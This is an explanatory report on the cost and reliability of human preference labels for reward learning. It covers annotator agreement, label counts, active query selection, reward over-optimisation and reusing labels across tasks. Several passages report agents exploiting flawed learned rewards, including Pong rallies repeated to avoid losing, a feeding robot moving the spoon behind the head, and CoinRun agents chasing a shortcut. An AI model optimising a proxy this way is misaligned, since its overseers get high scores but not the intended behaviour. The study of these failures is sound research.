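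A later paper, *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), ranked each annotator's response times only against that annotator's other times, to reduce the effect of some workers being faster than others. With simulated response times, this method matched an ordinary reward model while using 61% to 83% of the data. But in MultiPref, a set of real comparisons of language-model answers by 227 crowdworkers, response time was not a useful signal of preference strength. The workers had also recorded how strong their preferences were, rated separate qualities and written justifications, which may have made their response times less informative. Even without those extra tasks, differences in reading time would probably obscure the signal when answers are long.

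MultiPref has four judgements of each pair, and Kaufmann and colleagues treated closer agreement among them as a sign of a stronger preference. This raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points and let it match an ordinary reward model with about 30% fewer pairs. Asking workers directly whether a preference was slight or clear gained only 0.6 points, which could be chance. The agreement signal costs nothing extra if a buyer already pays for four judgements per pair. A buyer who had planned to pay for one per pair would need about 2.8 times as many judgements (0.7 × 4), even with the smaller number of pairs.

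### What disagreement costs

The rate at which people agree can be turned into a price. Assume that every query has one correct answer, that each person gets it wrong with the same probability e, and that their errors are independent. Two people then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Suppose two people answer independently with the same error rate and agree on 63% of queries, a figure chosen for illustration. Each person is then wrong about 24.5% of the time. Guessing would produce 50% agreement, so 63% is not far above chance.

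The information in such a label follows from Bıyık and colleagues' formula for the gain. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, the first term is 1 bit. The second term is the uncertainty caused by the person's errors:

information = 1 + e · log₂(e) + (1 − e) · log₂(1 − e)

With e at 0.245, this comes to about 0.20 bits, so a buyer needs at least five such labels to get as much information as one faultless label provides. For long answers, at $2.33 in wages per comparison, that much information costs about $12.

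Five labels on the same query do not add up to a faultless one, as the figures for majority votes show:

| People per query | Majority is wrong | Information in the verdict | Information per answer paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.5% | 0.20 bits | 0.20 bits |
| 3 | 15.1% | 0.39 bits | 0.13 bits |
| 5 | 9.8% | 0.54 bits | 0.11 bits |
| 9 | 4.5% | 0.73 bits | 0.08 bits |

Taking a majority vote of three answers to a query triples the price and cuts the error from 24.5% to about 15%. The same money would buy single answers to three different queries, which together provide 0.59 bits of information, compared with 0.39 from the majority vote. Part of the loss comes from discarding the vote count, since a 3-0 vote is stronger evidence than a 2-1 vote. Keeping the count raises the information from the vote only to 0.46 bits.

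If suitable queries are plentiful and the fitting method tolerates errors, a buyer gets more for the money by collecting answers to new queries than by collecting repeat answers to the same ones. Repeat answers are worth paying for in a test set, where each label has to be right, and on a small sample of the training data, where they are needed to measure agreement.

Real agreement can be somewhat higher than 63%. Four annotators judged the same 100 pairs of long answers for CH-Wang and colleagues, and their agreement on the better answer had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each side won about half the time, two annotators agreed on roughly 73.5% of pairs. Under the same assumptions, each annotator erred about 16% of the time, each label carried 0.37 bits of information, and a buyer would need about 2.7 judgments per faultless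 label, or $6.30 in wages.

Results from Hejna and Sadigh suggest how much error a learning algorithm can tolerate. Four people each trained a simulated arm to reach a target, using 48 queries per policy, and the researchers checked each person's answers against the true reward. The trained policies got worse only when accuracy fell below 75%. Two people who were each right 75% of the time would agree on 62.5% of queries, so the 63% agreement in the example corresponds almost exactly to that threshold. However, the study tested only four people on one easy task, so it can't establish a general limit.

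### Mistakes and differences of taste

The calculation above treats all disagreement as error, but differences in preference can produce the same agreement rate. Suppose nobody makes mistakes, and on every query 75.5% of people prefer one option and 24.5% prefer the other. Two people picked at random would again agree on 63% of queries, even though every label correctly records one person's preference.

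When about a quarter of people prefer the option the majority rejects, collecting more labels identifies the majority's choice more reliably but doesn't remove the disagreement. A reward model fitted to the pooled answers learns a moderate preference for the majority's choice, just as it would if everyone shared that preference but sometimes chose the wrong option.

CH-Wang and colleagues found that their annotators hardly ever marked exactly the same passages. They leaned towards reading this variation as information about the range of human preferences rather than as noise. An annotator who left a fault unmarked might still have agreed it was one if asked. Lambert lists whether disagreement is noise or signal as an open question about preference data.

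A buyer can partly separate mistakes from differences in taste by showing some people the same query twice, far enough apart that they have forgotten their first answer. Mistakes make people contradict themselves in a way that stable differences in taste do not. Suppose people repeat their own answer 80% of the time and agree with one another 63% of the time. The formula for agreement then gives an error rate of about 11% per answer, and the remaining disagreement implies that two people really want different things on about 28% of queries. Collecting more labels per query would average out the errors but would not remove these differences in preference.

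Errors may also be spread unevenly across queries. An agreement rate of 63% could arise because everyone answers 26% of the queries correctly and guesses on the other 74%. The average label would then carry 0.26 bits, a little more than before. Paying three people to guess on the same query would add no information, and a skip button or a better rule for selecting queries would save far more than a majority vote.

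Annotators' errors are not always independent. If most annotators favor length, for example, they will agree on the longer answer even when it is worse. High agreement would then make the labels look cheaper and more accurate than they are, and collecting more votes would only reinforce the mistake. Clearer instructions or a check against facts might help.

If the difference is one of taste, the buyer has to decide whose preferences the reward model should follow. Fitting a separate model to each group means buying enough labels for each one. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies a cheaper method, in which one model adapts to a new kind of person without retraining, using a few of that person's answers as examples. It proves that choices alone are not enough for this to work for every new kind of person, and that adding response times removes the obstacle.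 The proof assumes that people decide as the drift-diffusion model describes, which the MultiPref result gives some reason to doubt for long written answers.

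## How many comparisons one task needs, and why they are bought throughout training

The last number needed to calculate the cost is N, the number of comparisons a task needs. Each answer conveys a limited amount of information, which sets a minimum for N. How far N exceeds that minimum depends on the task, the learning method, and how the agent changes while people label its behaviour.

### What one answer can convey

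A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information. Adding a "tie" button raises the maximum to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, which is reached only when all three answers are equally common. A ranking of k items has k! possible orders, so it carries at most log₂(k!) bits.

| Items ranked | Possible orders | Pairs in the ranking | Most information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 bit |
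| 4 | 24 | 6 | 4.6 bits |
| 9 | 362,880 | 36 | 18.5 bits |

The longest InstructGPT rankings therefore gave OpenAI 36 pairs each, but no more information than about 18 perfect comparisons.

If 1,000 clips have nothing in common, so that judging one gives no information about the others, ranking them takes at least about 8,530 comparisons. Distinguishing all the possible orders requires about 8,530 bits, and each comparison gives at most one bit. A reward model can need fewer comparisons because it scores clips by features they share, such as the robot's speed, so a label on one clip changes the scores of all similar clips.

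The simplest reward model is linear: it multiplies each of d features by a weight and adds up the results. As Liu, Shi and Sun explain, fitting the weights to comparisons amounts to logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on the differences between the two options' features. Textbook theory for logistic regression then gives a rough count. If most pairs are close to fifty-fifty, and ε is the typical error one will accept in the predicted gap between two scores, then

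N ≈ 4d / ε²

An error of 0.5 would make one of two evenly matched options look like a 62% favourite. Keeping the error to 0.5 takes about 160 comparisons with 10 features, and halving the error quadruples that number. Language models describe a response with many more features. Liu, Shi and Sun list 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. With 4,096 features and an error of 0.5, the formula gives about 65,500 comparisons.

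The formula assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, that answers are independent and follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that N is large compared with d. It also assumes that the reward model will later score behaviour similar to what people compared, the assumption most likely to fail during training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises a 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues for linear rewards. The estimated weights converge, but a policy trained on the plain estimate can still fail. A pessimistic estimate, which lowers the estimated reward of behaviour with little evidence behind it, succeeds if the labels cover the right behaviour.

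A neural reward model doesn't need features chosen in advance, but it has to learn them from the labels as well. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) used segments of 50 time steps for its walking and running tasks, so each answer gave at most one bit of information about 100 time steps across two clips. No simple formula gives N for such a network, so the estimates come from experiments.

More information per answer does not guarantee better learning, either. Christiano and colleagues tried replacing comparisons with the exact total reward of each segment, which can carry far more than one bit. On the simulated robots, the reward model learned much better from comparisons, probably because reward sizes varied so much. On Atari games, neither kind of data was consistently better.

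They also found that longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame. People spent a while working out what was happening in very short clips, and beyond a certain length, the time they took grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length. The team tried to use the shortest clips in that range, which makes good use of a person's time.

### Counts from robots and games

The table separates labels from people and labels from scripted teachers. Meta-World is a benchmark of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks.

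| Experiment | Who answered | Labels | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, eight simulated robot tasks | People | 700 per task | Close to training on the true reward |
| The same, seven Atari games | People | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most games |
| The same, backflip | The researchers | 900 | Repeated backflips |
| Lee and colleagues, three walking and running tasks | Scripted teacher | 1,400 per task | Matched training on the true reward |
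| The same, four Meta-World tasks | Scripted teacher | Budgets of 2,500 to 10,000 | Matched training on the true reward |
| The same, two harder Meta-World tasks | Scripted teacher | Budgets of 25,000 and 50,000 | Matched training on the true reward |
| The same, backflip | The researchers | 50 | A backflip |

Hejna and Sadigh report that PEBBLE needs 25,000 queries to learn to open a drawer. They later used pre-training on other tasks to cut the largest query budgets by a factor of 20.

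The results with people come from a single run per task, so luck may have affected them. Christiano and colleagues also ran their system with scripted answers, which allows a rough comparison. On the simulated robots, human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient. The exception was a four-legged robot called Ant, where human labels did better than scripted ones because the instructions told people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright. On Atari, 5,500 human labels often did about as well as 3,300 scripted ones, or 40% fewer. The researchers suggest that human labels may have been less efficient there because people made mistakes, contractors working on the same run were inconsistent with each other, or uneven working hours concentrated the labels in a few parts of the game.

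The backflip used 50 labels from people and the drawer task used 25,000 from a scripted teacher, but this does not mean that people are 500 times as informative. The drawer task varied the starting and goal positions, and the researchers measured how often the arm succeeded. For the backflip, they only had to recognise the behaviour in a video. Researchers also have little reason to limit the number of labels when a script provides them for free, so they may use more than the task requires.

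For short clips, N was low enough by 2017 that labour and computing cost about the same. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari labels took about 5 hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for a run cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. That conclusion doesn't apply to comparisons that take seven minutes each.

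### Choosing which pairs to ask about

Ideally, a system would select the comparisons that would improve the agent most. Computing that improvement would require averaging over everything the agent might do, so researchers use simpler rules. The 2017 system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept those on which three reward models disagreed most. PEBBLE usually uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the answer is, and keeps the pairs whose predicted preferences are closest to fifty-fifty.

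These rules can select different pairs. If all three reward models give the first clip a 50% chance of being preferred, perhaps because the clips are equally good, entropy is at its highest but disagreement is zero. If the three models give it 10%, 50% and 90%, both measures are high.

Neither rule reliably beats choosing at random. Christiano and colleagues found that selecting pairs by disagreement made the results worse on some tasks. In tests by Lee and colleagues, both rules beat random selection on a four-legged robot and generally did better on the harder arm tasks. They did not improve results on two simpler walking and running tasks, and made little difference to closing a drawer or opening a window. Hejna and Sadigh also had mixed results, and cite two earlier studies for the view that active selection is not much more data-efficient than random sampling in practice. The robot and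 game tests used scripted teachers, so they probably overstate how well the selection rules would work with people.

Giving the system better pairs to choose from also reduces the number of labels needed. An untrained agent produces few clips worth comparing, so PEBBLE lets it explore for 10,000 time steps before the first query. During this phase, the agent receives an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The reward is the logarithm of the distance between the new state and its k-th nearest neighbour among the states already stored. The first queries then show more varied behaviour. Exploring first improved PEBBLE's results on the four-legged robot and helped a version of the 2017 method on two of the three walking and running tasks.

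### Pseudo-labels and stored experience

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) reduced the number of queries further by using the reward model to label some pairs. For pairs taken from the agent's stored behaviour, the model predicts which clip a person would prefer. If it gives one clip more than a 99% chance of being preferred, or 99.9% on some tasks, the algorithm trains on the prediction as a pseudo-label. It discards less certain predictions.

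A pseudo-label adds no new information about what the person wants, since it comes from the reward model's own prediction. Each one also has little effect. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, training on a prediction of 99% pushes each score by only 0.01, compared with 0.5 for a label on an evenly balanced pair. Many of these small pushes together help the reward model make more confident predictions about behaviour similar to what the teacher has judged. They reinforce an error if the teacher would judge the similar-looking behaviour differently. Lowering the confidence threshold for pseudo-labels to 95% made the results worse.

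SURF also creates variations of the pairs that the teacher has labelled. It cuts both clips to the same random length, starting at random points, and keeps the original label. This assumes that a person would give the same answer if the clips were slightly shifted or shortened, which is plausible for steady walking, but a cut could remove the moment that decided the comparison.

With 400 scripted answers, SURF learned to open a window as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE needed 2,500. In a separate test on walking, pseudo-labels and cropping each improved the results, most with only 50 or 100 answers. However, the scripted teacher in these experiments never made mistakes. With real people, the reward model could learn a wrong answer and repeat it in its pseudo-labels.

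PEBBLE rescores past experience, which saves labels less directly. The 2017 system used learning algorithms that rely on the agent's latest experience, partly because they cope better with a changing reward. Rescoring lets each new batch of answers improve the rewards for everything the agent has done. When Lee and colleagues tested 1,400 queries on the four-legged robot, rescoring improved the results significantly.

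Rescoring keeps the rewards up to date, but each preference label still refers only to the two clips that the person watched.

### Why people cannot give all the labels at the start

An early label becomes less useful as the agent improves, even though it is still true. Someone who preferred a robot that fell forwards to one that fell backwards would presumably have the same preference a month later. But once the robot can walk, it rarely falls either way, and the old label gives little guidance on which of two ways of walking is better.

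Christiano and colleagues tested whether comparisons need to be collected throughout training by collecting all the scripted answers at the beginning instead. The system did badly. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the agent learned strange behaviour by maximising that part. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played the same rally over and over.

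Their normal schedule spread the labels throughout training, with more early on. In the robot experiments, 25% of the comparisons came from an untrained policy. After that, the labelling rate fell in proportion to 2 / (T + 2), where T is the number of time steps in millions. The rate halved after 2 million steps and reached a tenth of its starting value after 18 million.

On Atari, the system also stopped using old labels. It trained the reward model only on the latest 3,000, so that labels on new behaviour would have enough influence. By the time people had given 5,500 labels, the first 2,500, or 45%, were no longer in use, even though this was a single task and its goal had not changed. The agent had already benefited from those labels, so the money spent on them was not wasted.

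Some labels also can't be collected until the agent produces the behaviour to be judged, as with the robot that had to grasp a block before moving it. This makes labelling harder to schedule. On PEBBLE's two hardest arm tasks, the scripted teacher answered 128 queries every 4,800 time steps, so 25,000 queries would take about 195 sessions. At 5 seconds per answer, a person would finish each session in about 11 minutes and then wait for the agent to produce new behaviour. The cost formula leaves out this waiting time, which matters unless the person has other work to do.

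Offline methods don't need new labels throughout training, because the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour that people can label in advance. *PEARL* (Liu et al.) reports that two such methods, Preference Transformer and IPL, still need hundreds of human labels. That is far fewer than PEBBLE's largest budgets, but it depends on recordings that already contain useful behaviour.

### How optimisation exploits a fixed reward model

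Training a policy on a reward model favours behaviour that scores highly, either because it is good or because of errors in the reward model. As training continues, these errors account for more of the high-scoring behaviour it finds. This is called over-optimisation, and it can make the policy worse even while its score is still rising.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of a person and trained proxy reward models on its preferences. They then optimised language models against the proxies and recorded how the gold score changed. They measured how far a language model had moved from its starting point using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every response the same probability and grows as those probabilities move apart.

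If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the change in gold score under reinforcement learning follows this formula:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The values of α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data, among other things. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, chosen for illustration, the formula gives:

| d | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
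| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 149 | 0 |

The gain peaks at a divergence of about 20 and has vanished by 149. A team that watched only the proxy score could miss the peak, so it needs some fresh judgements to know when to stop. In these experiments, adding a penalty for divergence, a common safeguard, raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score.

Methods without a separate reward model also over-optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score and found that the same formula fitted their results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

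### Why more labels at the start are a poor substitute

A reward model trained on more labels should withstand more optimisation, but Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how α and β change with the amount of data. Four years later, Aouad and colleagues proposed a rule for how the achievable gain depends on both the number of labels and the divergence.

Their mathematical model gives every possible response a quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A comparison therefore provides information only about the responses people have compared. If M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted divergence, and p the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt, then the expected gain is at most

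σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The logarithm appears because the best of m random draws improves slowly as m grows. For a normal distribution, the best draw is typically about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. Finding a slightly better response therefore requires many more candidates.

The bound also shows how many labels it takes to make use of a larger divergence. If M is less than (e^K − 1) / 2p, the number of labels is the tighter limit. The table uses the most favourable value, p = 1, and the earlier figure of $2.33 in wages for comparing two long answers.

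| Permitted divergence, K | Upper limit on the gain | Minimum number of labels | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2σ | 74 | $170 |
| 10 | 4.5σ | 11,000 | $26,000 |
| 15 | 5.5σ | 1.6 million | $3.8 million |
| 20 | 6.3σ | 243 million | $565 million |

These figures are not forecasts for a real project, because real reward models generalise from one response to another, which the mathematical model mostly rules out. But Aouad and colleagues found the same slow growth in experiments. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. Growth with the square root of log M fitted the gains closely, with an R² of 97% to 99%, and much better than linear or square-root growth did. The pattern also held with noisy labels, though none of the labels came from people.

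All the responses in these experiments came from one fixed language model, as they would if a developer bought every label before training. In that setting, each additional label helps less than the one before. A developer who trains on a first batch and then collects labels on the improved model's responses might do better, because the responses in the second batch would be better to begin with. The theorem does not cover repeated rounds, and the advantage would shrink if the improved model's responses were all very similar.

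### Fresh labels for language models

Language-model developers collect preferences in rounds. Lambert cites the 14 stages of data collection for Meta's Llama 2 and the repeated training stages of early Claude models. Developers try to use on-policy data, meaning responses from the model being trained, because models differ in their writing habits and a reward model is more reliable when trained on responses like those it will score.

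The need for on-policy data has less experimental support than the industry's practice might suggest. Lambert describes it as "not well documented". He cites *RewardBench 2*, a 2025 paper, as evidence and says that on-policy data is particularly important for effective training compared with popular datasets that combine responses from many models. That comparison shows the value of using responses from the model being trained, but not how quickly labels on responses from its earlier versions lose their value. The Llama 2 stages do not settle this either, because each new stage added more data as well as fresher data.

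InstructGPT was trained mostly on comparisons of responses from its starting model, which shows that older labels can still be useful, at least when a penalty keeps the model close to that starting point. According to Aouad and colleagues, a model that diverges only slightly needs relatively few labels. The 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues isolates the effect of when labels are collected better than this other evidence does, but it used games and simulated robots.

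Teams that buy labels in rounds also need to use them promptly. Lambert warns that preference data often goes stale and is wasted when a team cannot feed it straight into its training system. Example answers written by people don't have this problem, because developers train a base model to imitate them directly, and they don't have to match what the model currently writes.

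## Why a label given for one task misleads on another

Preference labels become less useful as an agent improves, even if the goal stays the same. When the goal changes, some also become wrong for the new task. How much a team can reuse depends on what it kept from the old task.

A finished project leaves behind labels, a reward model and a policy. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) point out in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that if the same robot will keep doing the same job in the same place, the team can keep the policy and discard the reward model. They argue that a method that works only in this case has learned a policy, and that its reward model was only a training aid. A real reward function should also be able to train a new agent.

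| What changes | Old labels | Old reward model | Old policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | Some are now wrong | Scores behaviour by the old goal | Pursues the old goal |
| The physics | Still correct, but may not cover what can now happen | May misjudge new situations | May fail, because its actions have new effects |
| The learner, which starts again from scratch | Still correct | May guide the beginner badly | Still works, but only as it did before |
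| The robot's sensors or joints | Correct for the old clips, but the stored numbers no longer fit | Can't take the new inputs | Can't control the new robot |

Labels are the most durable of the three, except when the goal changes.

### The same two clips under two goals

Suppose we have clips of a robot arm working on a drawer, and the reward is a weighted sum of two features: how far open the drawer ends up, in centimetres, and how smoothly the arm moves, on a scale from 0 to 5. In clip A, the drawer ends up 10 cm open and smoothness is 2. In clip B, the drawer stays shut and smoothness is 3.

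| Goal | Weights | Clip A (10, 2) | Clip B (0, 3) | Better clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer smoothly | (1, 1) | 12 | 3 | A |
| Close the drawer smoothly | (−1, 1) | −8 | 3 | B |

A person who labelled this pair for the opening task correctly chose A. If a team reuses that label for the closing task, it trains the reward model on a wrong answer. A correct reward model for closing scores B higher than A by 11, so the old label gives a loss of about 11, and its gradient pushes both scores in the wrong direction almost as strongly as the Bradley-Terry loss allows.

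People tend to mislabel pairs that are nearly equal, but reused labels go wrong on pairs like A and B, where the difference is obvious and any annotator would have answered confidently. A filter for hesitant or inconsistent answers would therefore miss these errors.

Some labels do carry over. Suppose that in a clip C the drawer also ends up 10 cm open, but the movement scores only 1 for smoothness. Clip A scores 12 and C scores 11 when the goal is to open the drawer, and they score −8 and −9 when the goal is to close it. The label "A is better than C" is correct for both tasks because the clips differ only in smoothness, which has the same weight in both. Wang and colleagues hope to reuse shared preferences like this one.

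### How often a reused label is right

For rewards of this kind, we can use geometry to find the share of old labels that are right for the new task. We write d for the features of the first clip minus those of the second. For A and B, d is (10, −1). A person whose weights are w prefers the first clip when w · d, the weighted sum of the differences, is positive. An old label is therefore right for the new task when w_old · d and w_new · d have the same sign.

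Assume that d is equally likely to point in any direction, and let θ be the angle between the two weight vectors.

1. The first clip wins under the old goal when d lies within 90° of w_old. Those directions form a half-circle.
2. The first clip wins under the new goal when d lies within 90° of w_new. This is the same half-circle, turned through θ.
3. The two half-circles overlap in an arc of π − θ, where the first clip wins under both goals.
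4. Directly opposite is an arc of the same size, where the second clip wins under both goals.

The two arcs together cover 2(π − θ) of the full circle of 2π, so

P(old label is right) = 1 − θ/π

The formula also holds with more than two features. Only the part of d in the plane of the two weight vectors affects either sum, and that part is equally likely to point in any direction in that plane.

The table starts from labels given for smooth opening, with weights (1, 1).

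| New goal | New weights | Angle | Old labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer, but give smoothness three times the weight | (1, 3) | 27° | 85% |
| Move smoothly and ignore the drawer | (0, 1) | 45° | 75% |
| Close the drawer smoothly | (−1, 1) | 90° | 50% |
| Close the drawer, smoothly or not | (−1, 0) | 135° | 25% |

For smooth closing, the old labels are right exactly half the time, which is no better than chance. With these weights, an old label is still correct whenever the two clips differ more in smoothness than in how far the drawer is open. Someone who knew both sets of weights could pick out the correct labels but wouldn't need them.

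The assumption that d is spread evenly is a strong one, and clips A and B suggest that it fails here, since they differ by 10 in opening and by 1 in smoothness. Multiplying each weight by the typical difference in its feature before measuring the angle corrects for this. If differences in opening are usually ten times as large as differences in smoothness, the vectors become (10, 1) and (−10, 1), the angle grows to about 169°, and only 6% of the old labels are right for closing.

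The same error rate can do more harm in reused labels than in careless ones. Hejna and Sadigh's trained policies held up until the accuracy of people's answers fell below 75%, which would correspond to a 45° angle between the old and new goals. If careless annotators get a quarter of the labels wrong at random, the errors tend to cancel out, and with enough labels the fitted weights still point roughly towards the right goal. But if a quarter are wrong because the goal has moved by 45°, the fitted weights point to the old goal however many labels there are, and an agent that should now only move smoothly would go on opening the drawer.

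Mixing old labels with new ones doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a team pools equal numbers of labels for smooth opening and smooth closing, with evenly spread differences. The opening labels raise the weight on the drawer's position by as much as the closing labels lower it, so the fitted weight is zero. Both sets favor smooth motion, so smoothness keeps a positive weight. An agent trained on this reward model would move its arm smoothly without opening or closing the drawer.

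### What comparisons leave undetermined

The goal may also stay the same while the environment changes. The old labels are still correct, but several reward functions may fit them equally well. In the old environment, they may all lead to the same behaviour, so nobody notices which one the reward model has learned. In the new environment, they can lead to different behaviour.

The best-known source of this ambiguity is potential-based shaping. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add

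γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 1, the additions cancel along the way, and a whole run gains only the potential of its last state minus that of its first. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that shaping never changes which policies are best. They also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, no other change is safe in general without further assumptions about the environment.

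A small example shows how shaping can cause trouble. A robot on a long track starts at position 0 and has to reach position 3 as quickly as possible. Each press of its "left" or "right" button moves it one position in that direction. The true reward is −1 per press until it arrives. A person compares complete runs, and the reward model learns to give 0 for pressing "right" and −2 for pressing "left". The learned reward equals the true reward plus the change in position, so it is a shaped version of it, with position as the potential. Now somebody reverses the wiring of the buttons.

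| Wiring | Run | True total | Learned total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Straight to the goal | −3 | 0 |
| Original | One step back, then to the goal | −5 | −2 |
| Reversed | Straight to the goal, by pressing "left" | −3 | −6 |
| Reversed | 100 presses of "right", away from the goal | −100 | 0 |

With the original wiring, the two rewards differ by the same constant on every complete run. They predict the same answer to every comparison, so no number of labels could distinguish them. If the wiring were reversed, an agent trained on the learned reward would press "right" and move away from the goal forever.

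The fault arises because the reward model scores the button rather than the movement. A model whose only input was the robot's position could not have learned this reward. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) pursued this idea for inverse reinforcement learning, where rewards are inferred from expert demonstrations. It reports that its method did much better than earlier ones and recovered rewards that could train new policies after the environment had changed significantly. Rewards learned from demonstrations are usually harder to reuse, and *oIRL* (2020), a later paper in the same line, describes them as generally "heavily entangled" with the environment's dynamics. A reward model that takes only positions also can't express a preference for gentle use of the motors.

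In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much ambiguity about the reward remains when labels are unlimited and follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. If people compare only complete runs, their answers don't change when the reward is shaped in a way that gives every starting state the same potential, and they don't determine the reward for anything the agent can't reach. Comparing clips of any length that may start anywhere removes the shaping ambiguity, so only the rewards for movements that are impossible in the old environment remain undetermined.

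Movements that were impossible in the old environment, and so were never labelled, may be possible in the new one. Suppose the old drawer has a stop at 20 cm and the new one doesn't. No label covers a drawer open to 40 cm, so its score depends on how the reward model extrapolates. If the model keeps giving higher scores the further the drawer opens past 20 cm, the agent will pull it out onto the floor.

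In theory, clip comparisons are a better basis for reuse than demonstrations. In the same analysis, Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from demonstrations can take essentially any value wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, provided that the reward may depend on the state an action leads to.

Researchers usually ask people to compare clips of equal length, which can't reveal a constant added to the reward at every step. That constant is harmless if all runs last equally long. But in a new task that ends when a drawer is open, a positive constant encourages the agent to delay, and a negative one encourages it to finish quickly, perhaps less smoothly.

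Real answers may also be too consistent to show how much better one option is than another. Suppose everyone always prefers A to B and B to C. An agent in an unpredictable environment may have to choose between a method that reliably produces B and one that produces A half the time and C the other half. The right choice depends on whether B is nearly as good as A or nearly as bad as C, but people would give the same answers in either case.

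### Cues that only happened to match

A reward model can also fit its labels by using a feature that merely accompanied what people wanted. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured the harm this does on three simulated tasks: moving an arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. A scripted teacher labelled 52,326 pairs, more than the largest number used in the PEBBLE experiments. The team tested each reward model on pairs it had not trained on, then used it to train policies.

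| Task | Reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Each reward model gave the poor policy trained on it a higher score than the policy trained on the true reward, so the fault was in the reward models and not in the policy training. On the feeding task, the scores were 277 and 124 respectively.

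In the feeding task, the robot should bring the spoon close to the mouth, so the true reward depends on the distance between them. In nearly all the clips, the spoon approached from in front of the face. The reward model learned to favour a low signed difference between the spoon and mouth positions, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. The true and learned rewards both rank a spoon at the mouth, where the difference is 0, above one 20 cm in front, where it is 20. But the learned reward ranks a spoon 10 cm behind the mouth, where the difference is −10, above one at the mouth. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the head.

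The learned rule could reach 97.6% accuracy on unseen pairs while relying on the shortcut, because those pairs came from the same collection of clips as the training pairs. On a new task, the shortcut could fail immediately. If the patient faced the other way, every approach would have negative differences, and the rule would prefer the more distant spoon in every pair, even though the goal had not changed.

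The labels for the feeding task were all correct, so a team that had kept them could add some pairs with the spoon behind the head and fit a new reward model. Tien and colleagues likewise stress the need for data that covers a wide range of behaviour, and for further queries that distinguish a real cause from something that only occurs alongside it.

Their other experiments show a difficulty with using one reward model for many tasks. The true reward for reaching depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the action. The trained policy's performance fell almost linearly as the team left more irrelevant features, such as joint angles and speeds, in the input. A general-purpose reward model needs many inputs, because a feature that is irrelevant to one task may determine the reward in another, but each extra input is also another possible shortcut.

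Collecting labels more detailed than comparisons would not necessarily help. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained a reward model on the exact values of the true reward, using an expert agent's behaviour. In a simple grid world, the model's output closely matched the true reward even though it computed something different. In a new version of the world, with an object that destroys the goal, the same model would have encouraged an agent to walk to that object and earn nothing.

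Reusing the policy instead carries a similar risk. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and agents learned to run right rather than fetch the coin. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) treats this as an agent pursuing the wrong goal. Tien and colleagues note that this can happen even when the reward is perfect, because the policy learns the shortcut on its own.

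### Good labels for the first agent, poor ones for the second

A new agent trained on an old reward model can fail even when the goal and the environment are unchanged. McKinney and colleagues trained an agent and a reward model together in the usual way, using a scripted teacher and HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a second agent from scratch. They kept the number of comparisons the same but varied how long the first agent practised between rounds of labelling, from a total of 1 million steps over the whole run to 8 million.

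Longer practice made the first agent better but the second agent worse. This is unlikely to be a fluke of one run, because McKinney and colleagues ran reward learning ten times at each setting and trained five new agents on each learned reward. They think the cause is the range of behaviour in the labels. With 8 million steps of practice, the first agent was already running well when the teacher judged most of its clips. The labels therefore distinguished good running from slightly better running, but contained little information about how to get from flailing to running, which a new agent needs.

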